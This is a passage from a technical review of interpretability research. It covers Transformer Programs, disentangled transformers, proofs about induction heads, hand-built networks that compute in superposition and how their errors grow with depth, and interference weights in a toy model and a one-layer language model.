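The frequency ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. A head had correctly counted four 4s. The output layer scores each possible answer by adding contributions from all variables. Without this count, the correct second answer, 3, was narrowly ahead of 4 (15.89 to 15.80). The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4.

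This explains one error, but Lee and colleagues could not recover the whole ranking algorithm. The program has 96 attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines of code. Each variable is readable on its own, but many feed into later steps and the final score. This is important evidence about how much difficulty the shared stream causes, because it shows that a model can be hard to understand even when its layers' outputs never overlap.

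### Limits of separation and limits of discrete operations

The weak results on some tasks could be due to the separated stream, the discrete operations, or the way training searches for a program. In the audit, Lee and colleagues also tested models in the middle of training, when their choices were still soft. One soft model got 90.50% of complete answers to addition problems right, but the program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% right. The stream was equally wide in both and each output had its own dimensions, so neither a lack of room nor the appending itself can explain the drop. On the double histogram task, all five models scored above 99.89% while they were soft, but the finished programs ranged from 32% to 100%.

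However, the soft models were not fully separated. A soft gate lets a head blend several variables in the k dimensions of its output, and later layers can learn to use the blend. Lowering the temperature prevents this blending. Part of the loss may therefore come from requiring each set of dimensions to hold a single variable, which is stricter than giving each layer its own space.

A test by Friedman and colleagues suggests that finding good gates is a major difficulty. They wrote a short program that reverses sequences of any length. Their design can represent this program, but training did not find it. A small model trained from random starting values on sequences of up to 16 tokens got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and all choices of input variables by hand and trained the remaining weights, accuracy was 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third.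 Accuracy was still about 95% when the MLP layer's inputs were learned instead of set by hand, but it fell to between 14% and 44% when either attention layer's inputs were learned.

Keeping outputs separate makes this search larger, because each one stays in the stream as another variable to choose from. In the frequency ranking programs, which have 16 heads and eight MLPs in each of four layers, a categorical head in the last layer selects its query, key and value from about 50 variables each. That gives about 125,000 combinations, and a hard gate must select one. An ordinary head doesn't need to select one because it can read a weighted mixture of variables.

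Other limits come from the operations themselves. Each query value matches only one key value, so a head can't easily attend to all smaller numbers, as human-written sorting programs do. Friedman and colleagues tried a looser rule and found similar accuracy but less readable programs, so this restriction is probably not the main problem. For addition, Lee and colleagues wrote a reference program that passes carries from one digit to the next and needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers. The two-digit numbers in their tests therefore need four layers, which some of the trained models had. The reference program uses a slightly different number format, but it suggests that the original 2.73% was not due to too few layers.

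Most of the evidence therefore points to discrete choices and the difficulty of learning them. The clear drawback of separation is that it makes the residual stream wider, which was manageable at this scale. A fairer test of separation alone would append outputs but let heads read any mixture of them, as the disentangled transformer does.

### The disentangled transformer

Nichani and colleagues borrowed the idea of appending outputs from Transformer Programs, but removed the discrete operations. Their model starts with one-hot codes for the token and its position, so the initial width is S + T for S possible tokens and T positions. Each head then computes ordinary soft attention over the stream and appends its result.

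The design also simplifies the weights. A standard head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, but the attention scores depend only on the product QKᵀ, so the disentangled transformer replaces them with a single matrix A. It has no value matrices to select what a head copies. Each head appends a weighted average of the whole stream at the positions it attends to, and the output matrix at the end of the network selects the useful parts. The model also has no MLP layers, which the tasks studied don't need.

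Copying the whole stream makes the width grow much faster than in a Transformer Program. If layer l has H_l heads, each of them appends a vector as wide as the existing stream, which gives

d_l = (1 + H_l) d_(l−1).

With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and 20 positions, the stream starts at 30 dimensions. A layer with one head doubles it to 60, and a second such layer doubles it to 120. A layer with 12 heads multiplies the number of dimensions by 13, so twelve of these layers would expand the original 30 to about 7 × 10¹⁴. At two bytes per number, the stream for a single token would take up 1.4 million gigabytes.

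The numbers are so large because the model reserves a separate block of dimensions for every possible route through the network, not just for each head's output. At each layer, information can either stay where it is or pass through one of the 12 heads, which gives 13¹² routes over 12 layers. By contrast, 19,200 dimensions would be enough to separate the sublayers of GPT-2 small. The disentangled transformer is therefore a tool for mathematical analysis, and its width is a poor guide to how wide a practical separated stream would need to be.

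### What the equivalence theorem requires

The equivalence theorem of Nichani and colleagues, which concerns attention-only transformers without normalization, has two parts:

- For every standard attention-only transformer, whatever its stream width d, there is a disentangled transformer with the same depth and the same number of heads that gives the same output for every input sequence.
- For every disentangled transformer, there is a standard attention-only transformer with the same depth, the same number of heads and a stream width of d_L that gives the same output for every input sequence. Here d_L is the final width of the disentangled model.

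So a standard model of any width can be rewritten in disentangled form, but the theorem guarantees the reverse conversion only when the standard model is as wide as the disentangled one. That width is 120 dimensions in the small example and 7 × 10¹⁴ in the large one.

This width is sufficient but not always necessary. An induction head for 10 tokens and 20 positions needs space for the current token, its position, the previous token and the answer. Without overlap, these take 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 50 dimensions, less than half of the theorem's 120.

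The proof of the first part shows what happens to interference. It constructs a matrix Z with one column for each dimension of the disentangled stream. The column is the direction that represents this dimension in the standard model. If h is the standard stream and h̃ the disentangled one, then h = Z h̃ at every layer. The disentangled model reproduces the standard model's attention scores when

A = Zᵀ Q Kᵀ Z.

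If the standard stream is narrower than the disentangled one, the columns of Z can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. The disentangled stream has no such overlap, but the outputs have to stay the same, so the effects of the overlap move into A. The entries of A are virtual weights, and they include any interference weights that the overlapping columns produce. Rewriting the model in disentangled form therefore makes its interference visible in the weights but does not remove it.

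### Proofs about induction heads

Separated dimensions let researchers follow individual parts of a weight matrix during training. Nichani and colleagues used this to study how a model learns which earlier token each token depends on. In their task, every sequence has its own random table of probabilities for which token follows which. The same positions depend on each other in every sequence, but the model has to learn which ones from the data. If each token depends on the one before it, the best strategy is a form of induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages over the tokens that followed them.

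During training, almost all entries in the weight matrices of two-layer disentangled transformers stayed small, except in three blocks. One block, in the first layer, came to match the pattern of dependencies between positions. Another, in the second layer, compared the current token with the tokens that the first layer had retrieved. The third, in the output matrix, returned the answer.

Their proof uses a reduced model in which the other blocks are fixed at zero and the output block is already in place. Training first adjusts the first layer and then the second. They show that the gradient for attention from one position to another is related to how much information the two tokens carry about each other. A token can't carry more information about a distant ancestor than about its direct parent, so attention to the parent grows fastest. By the end of training, almost all of the first layer's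 attention goes to the parent, and the prediction error approaches the lowest possible value as the sequences get longer. The theorem covers dependencies in which each token has at most one parent.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies how an induction head forms without training the layers in separate stages. The model sees a series of items paired with labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. If all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head, and it formed just as well when only those three could change.

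Having only the three parameters also makes it possible to calculate how long learning takes. The output layer learns first, because untrained attention averages over the whole sequence and this average contains the right label, though only with a weight of about 1/N. The second attention layer learns next, and the first learns last. The total time grows with N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The proof assumes that all inputs are exactly at right angles to each other and that the model is always asked about the last pair.

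D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, study a task in which the model must infer from the sequence which earlier token matters. In one sequence each token might depend on the previous one, and in another on the token three steps back. They construct a three-layer disentangled transformer that solves this task. The first layer calculates how well each possible distance explains each token, the second combines this evidence over the whole sequence, and the third copies the token at the distance with the most support. They prove that, in some cases, the result approaches that of the best statistical method as sequences get longer.

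Their construction also shows a kind of interference that appending does not prevent, because it arises within the output of a single head when that head combines several tokens. The first layer stores its evidence in dimensions that correspond to positions. Evidence from neighboring tokens about different distances can then fall into the same dimension, and a head that averages over these tokens mixes it. The construction avoids this with one head in the second layer for each possible distance (if the distances are consecutive), and each head attends only to tokens whose evidence doesn't collide.

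### Whether the proofs apply to crowded streams

All of these proofs concern models with enough dimensions to keep everything separate, which real transformers lack. The equivalence theorem only partly resolves this problem, because it shows that the two designs can compute the same outputs, but not that training leads them to the same solution. The disentangled model trains A directly, while a standard model trains Q, K, the value matrices and usually the embeddings, and gradient descent can take a different path when the weights are arranged differently.

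A better reply is that the proofs identify the algorithm, and a standard model may learn the same algorithm with a different encoding. Researchers can check this by comparing the models' attention patterns, which they can do however the streams are organized. Three of the papers made this comparison, but their standard models differed in how crowded their streams were.

The standard model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* learned a clear induction head, but it had 2,048 dimensions for 32 tokens and 32 positions. Keeping everything the two heads could copy in separate dimensions would have taken only 256 of them. The result therefore supports the proof's description of the algorithm, but it doesn't show what happens when the residual stream is crowded.

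Nichani and colleagues trained a standard model with MLP layers, 30 dimensions, 10 tokens and 20 positions. Its token and position vectors were random and fixed, so two of them typically overlapped by about 0.18. An induction head needs 50 dimensions to avoid overlap. The first layer's average attention pattern still matched the dependencies between positions. However, tokens without a parent seemed to attend to the first token in one of the standard models, whereas in the disentangled construction they attend equally to all earlier tokens. The researchers checked only the first layer in this way.

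The strongest evidence comes from D'Angelo and colleagues, who used sequences with 128 positions and five possible tokens. One-hot codes for the positions and tokens take up 133 dimensions, and the disentangled construction for three possible distances ends with 2,128. Standard transformers with 64 dimensions performed as well as the construction. The attention patterns in the first and third layers of a trained standard model were nearly identical to the construction's, while the second layer collected the evidence in a slightly different way.

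The differences were larger when the second layer had fewer heads than possible distances. With a single head, trained models did better than the corresponding construction. The first and third layers still behaved as the theory predicts, but the second seemed to combine evidence from many tokens in a compact form that D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret.

The reply to the objection is therefore right about the overall algorithm, at least in these small models. The proofs correctly predict where most heads attend, even when the stream is too narrow to give each variable its own dimensions. They are less informative about how a model stores information in so little space, which is what makes a crowded stream hard to read. Each model also learned only one task, so its few variables did not have to share the stream with those of many unrelated algorithms, as they would in a language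 model.

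## Many small circuits packed into one network: how errors grow with depth

A network that runs many unrelated algorithms may perform more computations than it has neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition. It is harder than storing features in superposition, because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Theorists study it by designing the weights by hand, which lets them calculate how the errors grow with depth.

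### Computing every pairwise AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a task for a single layer. The input has m features, each 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1. For every pair of features, the network has to determine whether both are 1. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

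The construction shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether features 3 and 17 are both active, a linear readout averages all neurons that read both. If these are the only active features, each of those neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If feature 42 is also active, the neurons that read all three output 2, which makes the average slightly too high. Few of the averaged neurons read a third active feature, because the subsets are random and few features are active.

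For a fixed k and a maximum error ε, the number of neurons grows like (log m)⁸/ε², much more slowly than the number of pairs. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly like √m/ε². Hänni and colleagues prove these results only for very large m. Shi and colleagues note that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula taken at face value gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair.

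*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for a related case, in which every AND has its own output unit but all units read the same crowded vector. For 10,000 features with 50 active, its finite-size formula shows that computing all 50 million pairs correctly at once takes a width of about 4,900, even with the best threshold. That is more than six times the width of GPT-2 small. Getting every pair right is a strict requirement, but the figure shows that computing with features can take much more width than storing them.

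### Correcting errors between layers

If a network chains such layers, the error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It takes a list of zeros and ones stored with a little interference and writes the same list with less interference. For a fixed k and ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d can then emulate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5, using twice the circuit's depth. A network of width 10,000 could emulate about a million logic gates per circuit layer. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for it as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

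*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower limits on the number of neurons needed. For a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, while storing m features can take as few as log m. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, so a layer of width d can compute nearly d² outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this higher capacity to thresholding after each stage, which turns approximate values back into exact ones. Shi and colleagues explain that the lower limit applies to an architecture whose weights must be able to implement any task in a large family. A single fixed task, such as computing all pairwise ANDs, can take fewer neurons.

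### Packing whole networks

Other researchers extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, which they call circuits. Suppose T circuits, each with c neurons per layer, are packed into one large network of the same depth with D neurons per layer. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/c circuits would fit. The scheme fits more than that, provided at most k circuits are active on any input.

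The first version, from 2024, was for networks with a residual stream. It gave each circuit a random subspace of the stream and used several neurons of the large network to represent each of the circuit's neurons. Its designers concluded that the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits together, ignoring logarithmic factors. But they had miscalculated how errors pass from layer to layer, and the errors grow too fast in this version.

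Their corrected version from 2025 places the circuits differently. To simplify the analysis, it also drops the residual stream and uses a plain deep MLP, in which each layer's activations replace those of the layer before. Its capacity, up to logarithmic factors, is

T_max ≈ D²/(k²c²).

The designers point out that some such limit is unavoidable, because the large network's weights have to contain the information in all the circuits' weights. Each layer has D² weights, and each circuit needs c² of them. With D = 1,000, c = 4 and one active circuit, the formula gives 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 if each has its own neurons. With 62,500 circuits, however, the errors would be about as large as the signal.

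### One layer of the corrected construction

The designers' main test used these values of D and c, with 557 circuits. Each layer's 1,000 neurons form four groups of 250, one for each of a circuit's four neurons. Each circuit neuron has six copies in its group, at evenly spaced positions. A circuit with a spacing of 7 might use positions 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38, and one with a spacing of 11 might use 3, 14, 25, 36, 47 and 58. These two share only position 3. A rule based on prime factors limits the spacings so that no two circuits share more than one position in a group.

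The next layer reads a circuit's neuron by averaging its six copies. It then applies the circuit's own weights and writes the results to the circuit's new positions. The large weight matrix is the sum of these operations over all circuits. The construction reshuffles the positions at every layer because the noise would grow faster if the same circuits kept sharing neurons.

Interference enters through the shared neurons. Suppose that circuit A is active, circuit B is inactive, and they share one of B's six copies. B should read zero, but it reads one sixth of A's value. With S copies, two circuits share a position with probability S²c/D, or about 14% here. The mean squared error from one active circuit is therefore 0.14 × (1/6)², which is about 0.004, or c/D. With k active circuits, the typical error in an inactive one is

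√(kc/D),

or 0.06 for k = 1. The number of copies cancels out of this average, but having more copies limits the damage in the worst case.

The larger problem arises in the next layer. B's weights are still in the large matrix even though B is inactive, so the layer applies them to B's false reading and sends the result to B's neurons. Some of those neurons may also belong to A, and A's own signal can then return to A as noise. Every inactive circuit can contribute, so the noise depends on the total number of circuits T as well as the number that are active. If nothing stopped it, each layer would multiply the noise by √(Tc/D). With 557 circuits the factor is 1.5, and the noise would grow about fivefold over four layers.

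The ReLU prevents most of this growth. The construction requires that small inputs leave an inactive circuit's neurons at or below their threshold, where they output exactly zero. Neurons that belong only to inactive circuits therefore pass no noise on, and noise doesn't build up in those circuits. Active circuits pick up new noise in every layer because their neurons can't let the signal through without also passing the noise that comes with it.

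### How large the error becomes

From layer 2 on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is about

√((l − 1) × kTc²/D²).

The estimated error grows with the square root of depth. For 557 circuits with one active, it is 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.19 at layer 5, leaving out constant factors. The designers derived this formula by treating the errors as independent and assuming they never become large enough to switch on an inactive circuit. They did not prove it as a theorem.

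The formula also implies that small networks gain little from sharing neurons. At a width of 1,000 with one active circuit, T must stay below 0.01 × (1,000/4)² = 625 to keep the error at layer 2 below 0.1. That is 2.5 times the 250 circuits that would fit with separate neurons. At a width of 10,000, the limit is 62,500, which is 25 times the 2,500 that would fit with separate neurons.

### A test with rotations

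The designers tested the scheme by setting the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in every layer, but only if an indicator α is 1. Plain rotations would not have worked, because a rotation turns a small error into another small error instead of zero. Two of the circuit's four neurons carry the indicator from layer to layer and clean it up:

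α_new = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This gives 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α from 0.75, so it removes small errors.

The designers ran five rotations in a row. The vectors have length 1, so a circuit with an error of 1 does no better than one that always outputs zero. With one active circuit, the average error stayed below 1 for the first four rotations, and all 557 circuits stayed below 1 for the first two. With two active circuits, all 557 stayed below 1 only for the first rotation. With three, the error of at least one circuit reached 1 or more on the first rotation.

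Part of the problem was that the original error calculation did not account for the similar weights of the rotation circuits. A more detailed formula for these circuits gives an error at layer 5 of about 0.17 with one active circuit and 0.69 with two.

The predictions were mostly accurate while the errors were small, but then the errors grew faster than predicted. Once the error in an indicator exceeded 0.25, the cleanup step no longer removed it. Inactive circuits began to switch on and let more noise through, which switched on others. The designers call this a seizure. One of them later said that the framework works when T(c/D)² is below 0.004. For a width of D = 1,000 and c = 4, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without any sharing. For D = 10,000, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing.

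### Whether networks can tolerate noise between layers

The designer of a competing scheme doubts that any construction with noise in its intermediate layers is practical. Neural networks can amplify small changes to their input, and formulas that ignore constant factors don't show by how much. If each layer doubles the error, an error of 0.05 grows to 0.8 after four layers. The packing scheme assumes that active circuits don't amplify errors. The test used rotations, which satisfy this assumption because they leave lengths unchanged, but it still failed within five layers. This supports the objection, at least for networks of this size.

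The competing scheme has no error, but it allows only one active circuit. It divides the D neurons into D/c blocks and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The circuit's values alternate between its two blocks from layer to layer, while large negative biases switch off every other block. With D = 1,000 and c = 4, it fits all 62,500 circuits and needs about 258 extra neurons and two extra layers. Its designer tested a similar version with 16,384 circuits on single layers. The input has to specify which circuit to run, whereas a language model usually has to work this out from the text.

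Error correction is another possible answer to the objection, but it works only for variables with a limited set of values. A network can round an indicator to 0 or 1, but rounding an arbitrary angle would lose information. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affected its output, which they call weak evidence of error correction.

### What trained networks learn

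Training does not necessarily produce these constructions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained one-layer networks to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time in most experiments. Each neuron read every input rather than a small subset, and gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their pair of weights, and a weighted sum of the classes gives the AND. Newgas estimates that this dense solution has less error than the sparse one when few inputs are active and the layer is wide.

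A one-layer network has no later layer to protect from its noise, though, and in the packing scheme the largest errors appear only from layer 2 on. In a preliminary experiment by one of the scheme's designers, one-layer networks connected circuits to neurons sparsely only after the designer added noise to their inputs to imitate an earlier layer.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with a single layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs. When they minimized the squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. When they instead minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. This solution was sparse, with each input using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 inputs.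 They leave open whether deeper networks would learn error correction.

An earlier version of this model had a residual stream, and interference in the stream made it look as if the model computed in superposition. The stream stored the 100 inputs along slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions, so each input came out mixed with small amounts of the others. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) showed that this has the same effect as adding a mixing term to the target the neurons have to learn. The network did better than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the others, but only when the target included this term. A low error in a model with a shared stream is therefore weak evidence of computation in superposition unless researchers check for such mixing.

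Real models may also be far from the theoretical limits. One designer of the packing scheme reports that a layer rarely seems to have more independent parts than neurons, based on very early work on splitting the weights of GPT-2 small into such parts.

### What a residual stream would change

The designers say their corrected results extend to networks with a residual stream if the circuits are placed differently than in the first version. They don't give this construction or its error bound, so the effects described here are inferences from how a residual stream works.

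A residual stream would mainly help by letting circuits avoid recomputing variables that stay the same. In the rotation test, half of each circuit's neurons only pass the indicator on. A stream would preserve the indicator without them, so the number of neurons a circuit needs per layer, c, might fall from four to two. If the error formula still held, halving c would allow four times as many circuits.

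However, errors would persist too. In the plain MLP, noise in an inactive circuit disappears when its neurons output zero, but a residual connection carries the noise past those neurons. Suppose each of the 24 additions in GPT-2 small caused an independent error of 0.05 in a stored indicator. The typical total would be 0.05 × √24, or about 0.24, almost too large for the cleanup step to remove. If all the errors had the same sign, they would reach 0.25 after five additions. A later layer could overwrite the indicator with its rounded value, but it could not clean up an angle this way.

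Old results would also stay in the stream. If the active circuits write the same number of new values in each layer and nothing erases them, the stream holds 12 times as many values after 12 layers as after one. By the formula for a single read, the typical interference is then about 3.5 times as large. The size of this extra error in practice depends on how much trained models erase.

A stream would also let a circuit spread its copies over several layers. Writes from different layers add up, so the six copies of a neuron could sit in six successive MLP layers, and a later layer could still read their average. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. It would make more neurons available to each circuit and could reduce collisions, but anyone who examined one layer at a time would find only a sixth of the signal in each.

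## Interference weights, from a toy model to a one-layer language model

The designers of the packed networks set the weights themselves, so they knew every circuit in advance. In a trained model, researchers have to work out the circuits from the weights, and interference makes this harder by creating connections that no circuit uses. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have studied these interference weights in toy models, where they knew the correct connections, and in a one-layer language model small enough to measure how single connections affect its predictions.

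### Why perfect features would not be enough

Even if researchers knew the direction of every feature in a model and could calculate the virtual weight between any two, they might not be able to read the model's algorithm from the largest weights. The features write to and read from a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections between them have to share space too. Chris Olah called this "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023).

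Let A_kl be the weight that feature k in one layer should ideally have on feature l in a later layer, and let u_k and v_l be the features' unit directions. If the network stores all the ideal weights in one small matrix by adding them up, the connection that researchers find between features i and j is

V_ij = A_ij + Σ A_kl (u_i · u_k)(v_j · v_l),

where the sum runs over all other pairs. Each ideal weight leaks into other connections, in proportion to the overlap between the two source features times the overlap between the two targets.

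For example, a feature for Python code might correctly have a weight of 1 on a feature for indentation. If the direction for French text overlaps with the one for Python code by 0.2, French text gets a weight of 0.2 on indentation, although the two are unrelated. French text also gets a weight of 0.04 on any feature that overlaps with indentation by 0.2. Each of these interference weights is small, but a model with thousands of features has millions of them.

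This error comes from the model's own weights, so better tools for finding features can't remove it. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream width of 256 has about 16.8 million virtual weights between input tokens and output tokens, but only 2.1 million parameters determine them.

### A toy model with 100 features

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked for interference weights in the kind of network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used to study superposition. It compresses an input x with 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers it:

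x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature is present in 2% of inputs, so an input contains two features on average. The researchers treated the network as a simple circuit that copies each feature to its own output. Its virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW. An ideal copying circuit would set the 100 weights that connect each feature to itself to 1 and the other 9,900 to 0, but 20 dimensions are too few for this. If all 100 feature directions have length 1, Shi and colleagues' limit on total overlap implies that the unwanted weights have a typical size of at least 0.2.

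Here anyone can see which weights are unwanted. For models whose circuits nobody knows, Olah and colleagues proposed two definitions of an interference weight:

- One definition compares the virtual weights with ideal weights, which are roughly those that training would find if it could set every connection separately. Interference is the difference between the two.
- The other definition uses the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Researchers set one virtual weight to zero and measure how the loss changes. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

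The definitions can give different results. If a weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, it contains −0.2 of interference by comparison with the ideal. But removing the weight would probably raise the loss, so it is a real weight by the loss definition.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the training examples, and compared each virtual weight across the two networks. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights formed more regular patterns but still differed between the networks. Josh Batson, also at Anthropic, had earlier found something similar when he compared the output weights of two one-layer language models, which suggested that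 language models have interference weights too.

### Real and interference weights of the same size

In the copying network, the real weights are mostly the largest, so a researcher could find them by ignoring small weights. This doesn't work as well in language models. Olah and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Its weights to some unrelated tokens are as large as its weights to some tokens that occur in base64.

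Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem with a harder task. The network had to compute y = ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its input, where A is a fixed random matrix and v lowers every output slightly. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and each feature was present in 30% of inputs. The features formed eight groups of 16, with connections only within groups. About 10% of the possible connections within a group were real, which makes about 205 real weights among 16,384 virtual weights. After training, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. However, they could only produce this result by stopping training early, and they describe all of these experiments as preliminary.

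Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model. Anthropic's tools already find tens of millions of features in some models, and ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Comparing these connections with ideal weights would require training a matrix with that many entries, and the loss definition would require testing each entry separately.

Olah and colleagues therefore tried cheaper measures. One of them, which Anthropic researchers had already used under the name expected residual attribution, multiplies a virtual weight by the average activation of its source feature, counting only inputs on which the target is also active:

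ERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)].

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and target, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0. A weight of 0.2 scores 0.006 if the two features are active together on 1% of inputs and the source's average activation on those inputs is 3. A related measure counts inputs more heavily when the target is strongly active. In the toy model, such measures looked much more promising when the researchers judged them by the total effect of the identified weights on the loss, rather than by the number of real weights identified.

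The standard methods engineers use to recover a signal from a few measurements may not recover the ideal weights from the compressed ones. These methods assume that compression adds the ideal weights together, as in the formula for V_ij, but Olah and colleagues doubt that networks always do this. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them in opposite directions along one line. A single weight of 2 then doubles both. Adding the two ideal weights would give 4, so sharing a weight can work more like taking a maximum than a sum.

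### Rewriting a one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss definition to a language model they trained on English text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one attention layer of four heads, one MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, a stream width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization so that every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices and does not depend on the rest of the input.

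Tokens are easy to interpret, but the MLP's neurons are polysemantic. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which they trained to reproduce the layer's output using 4,096 rarely active features that are easier to interpret. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the output exactly, so they added its error back as a correction not attributed to any particular weight. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The input has 5,120 entries, a one-hot code for 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

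| Connection | Number of pairs | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input directly to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input directly to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input through attention to logit | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input through attention to feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

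The model expands to about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters. The effects of overlapping directions now appear in the virtual weights, as they do when a standard model is converted into a disentangled transformer.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues asked how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and whether it makes them better or worse.

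They call the size of the change effectiveness. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's predictions with and without the weight. If a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit and p is the list of predicted probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) is the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the training text. The researchers call this Fisher effectiveness because the variance can also be written with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits.

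For a weight w that feeds a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)],

where s is the activation of the source. A large weight therefore has little effect if the model already considers its target very unlikely. Take a weight of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3. Whenever its source is active with s = 1, it contributes 0.105. A weight of 3 on a token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.00045, less than 1/200 as much, although the weight is three times as large.

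Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, in units called nats. For a weight that feeds logit j, removal changes the loss on a given token by

ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw,

but the second term, sw, applies only when j is the correct token. If w is positive, the first term is negative: removing the weight takes probability away from token j and gives it to all others, which helps whenever another token is correct. The second term is the price of removing the weight when j is correct. A helpful weight is one for which this price outweighs the benefit on average.

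Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. They calculated effectiveness, which takes little compute, for every virtual weight over 537 million tokens. Helpfulness also takes little compute for weights that feed logits directly, but it takes a lot for the rest, so they estimated it for samples of weights over a billion tokens.

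### From "IN" to "utions"

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After ACETYLCHOL and the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". The model's prediction is the sum of the scores from the direct path (the current token and its position), the attention layer and the MLP layer. None of the three scores "E" highest. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. But "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, while their other high-scoring tokens differ.

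The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit leads to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so it is never the correct answer and the sw term in the formula never applies. Whenever the weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, so it is an interference weight under the loss definition.

Training may have left this weight in place for two reasons. First, other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight has little effect. Its effectiveness is about 1,000 times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". In the earlier illustration, with a weight of 3 and a probability of 0.0001, removing the weight would lower the loss by only about 0.0001 nats each time the source token appeared. Second, training can't change this weight alone. The weight is the product of the vector for "IN" in the embedding and the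 vector for "utions" in the output layer, and changing either vector would change thousands of other virtual weights.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top group. The top tokens were all capital letters that plausibly continue "IN", with "T" first and "E" second.

Sorting by effectiveness makes such a difference because the virtual weights vary much less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. However, no clear gap separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

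### Why sorting the weights is not always enough

Large weights are not always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to a Chinese full stop and to tokens that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness changes little.

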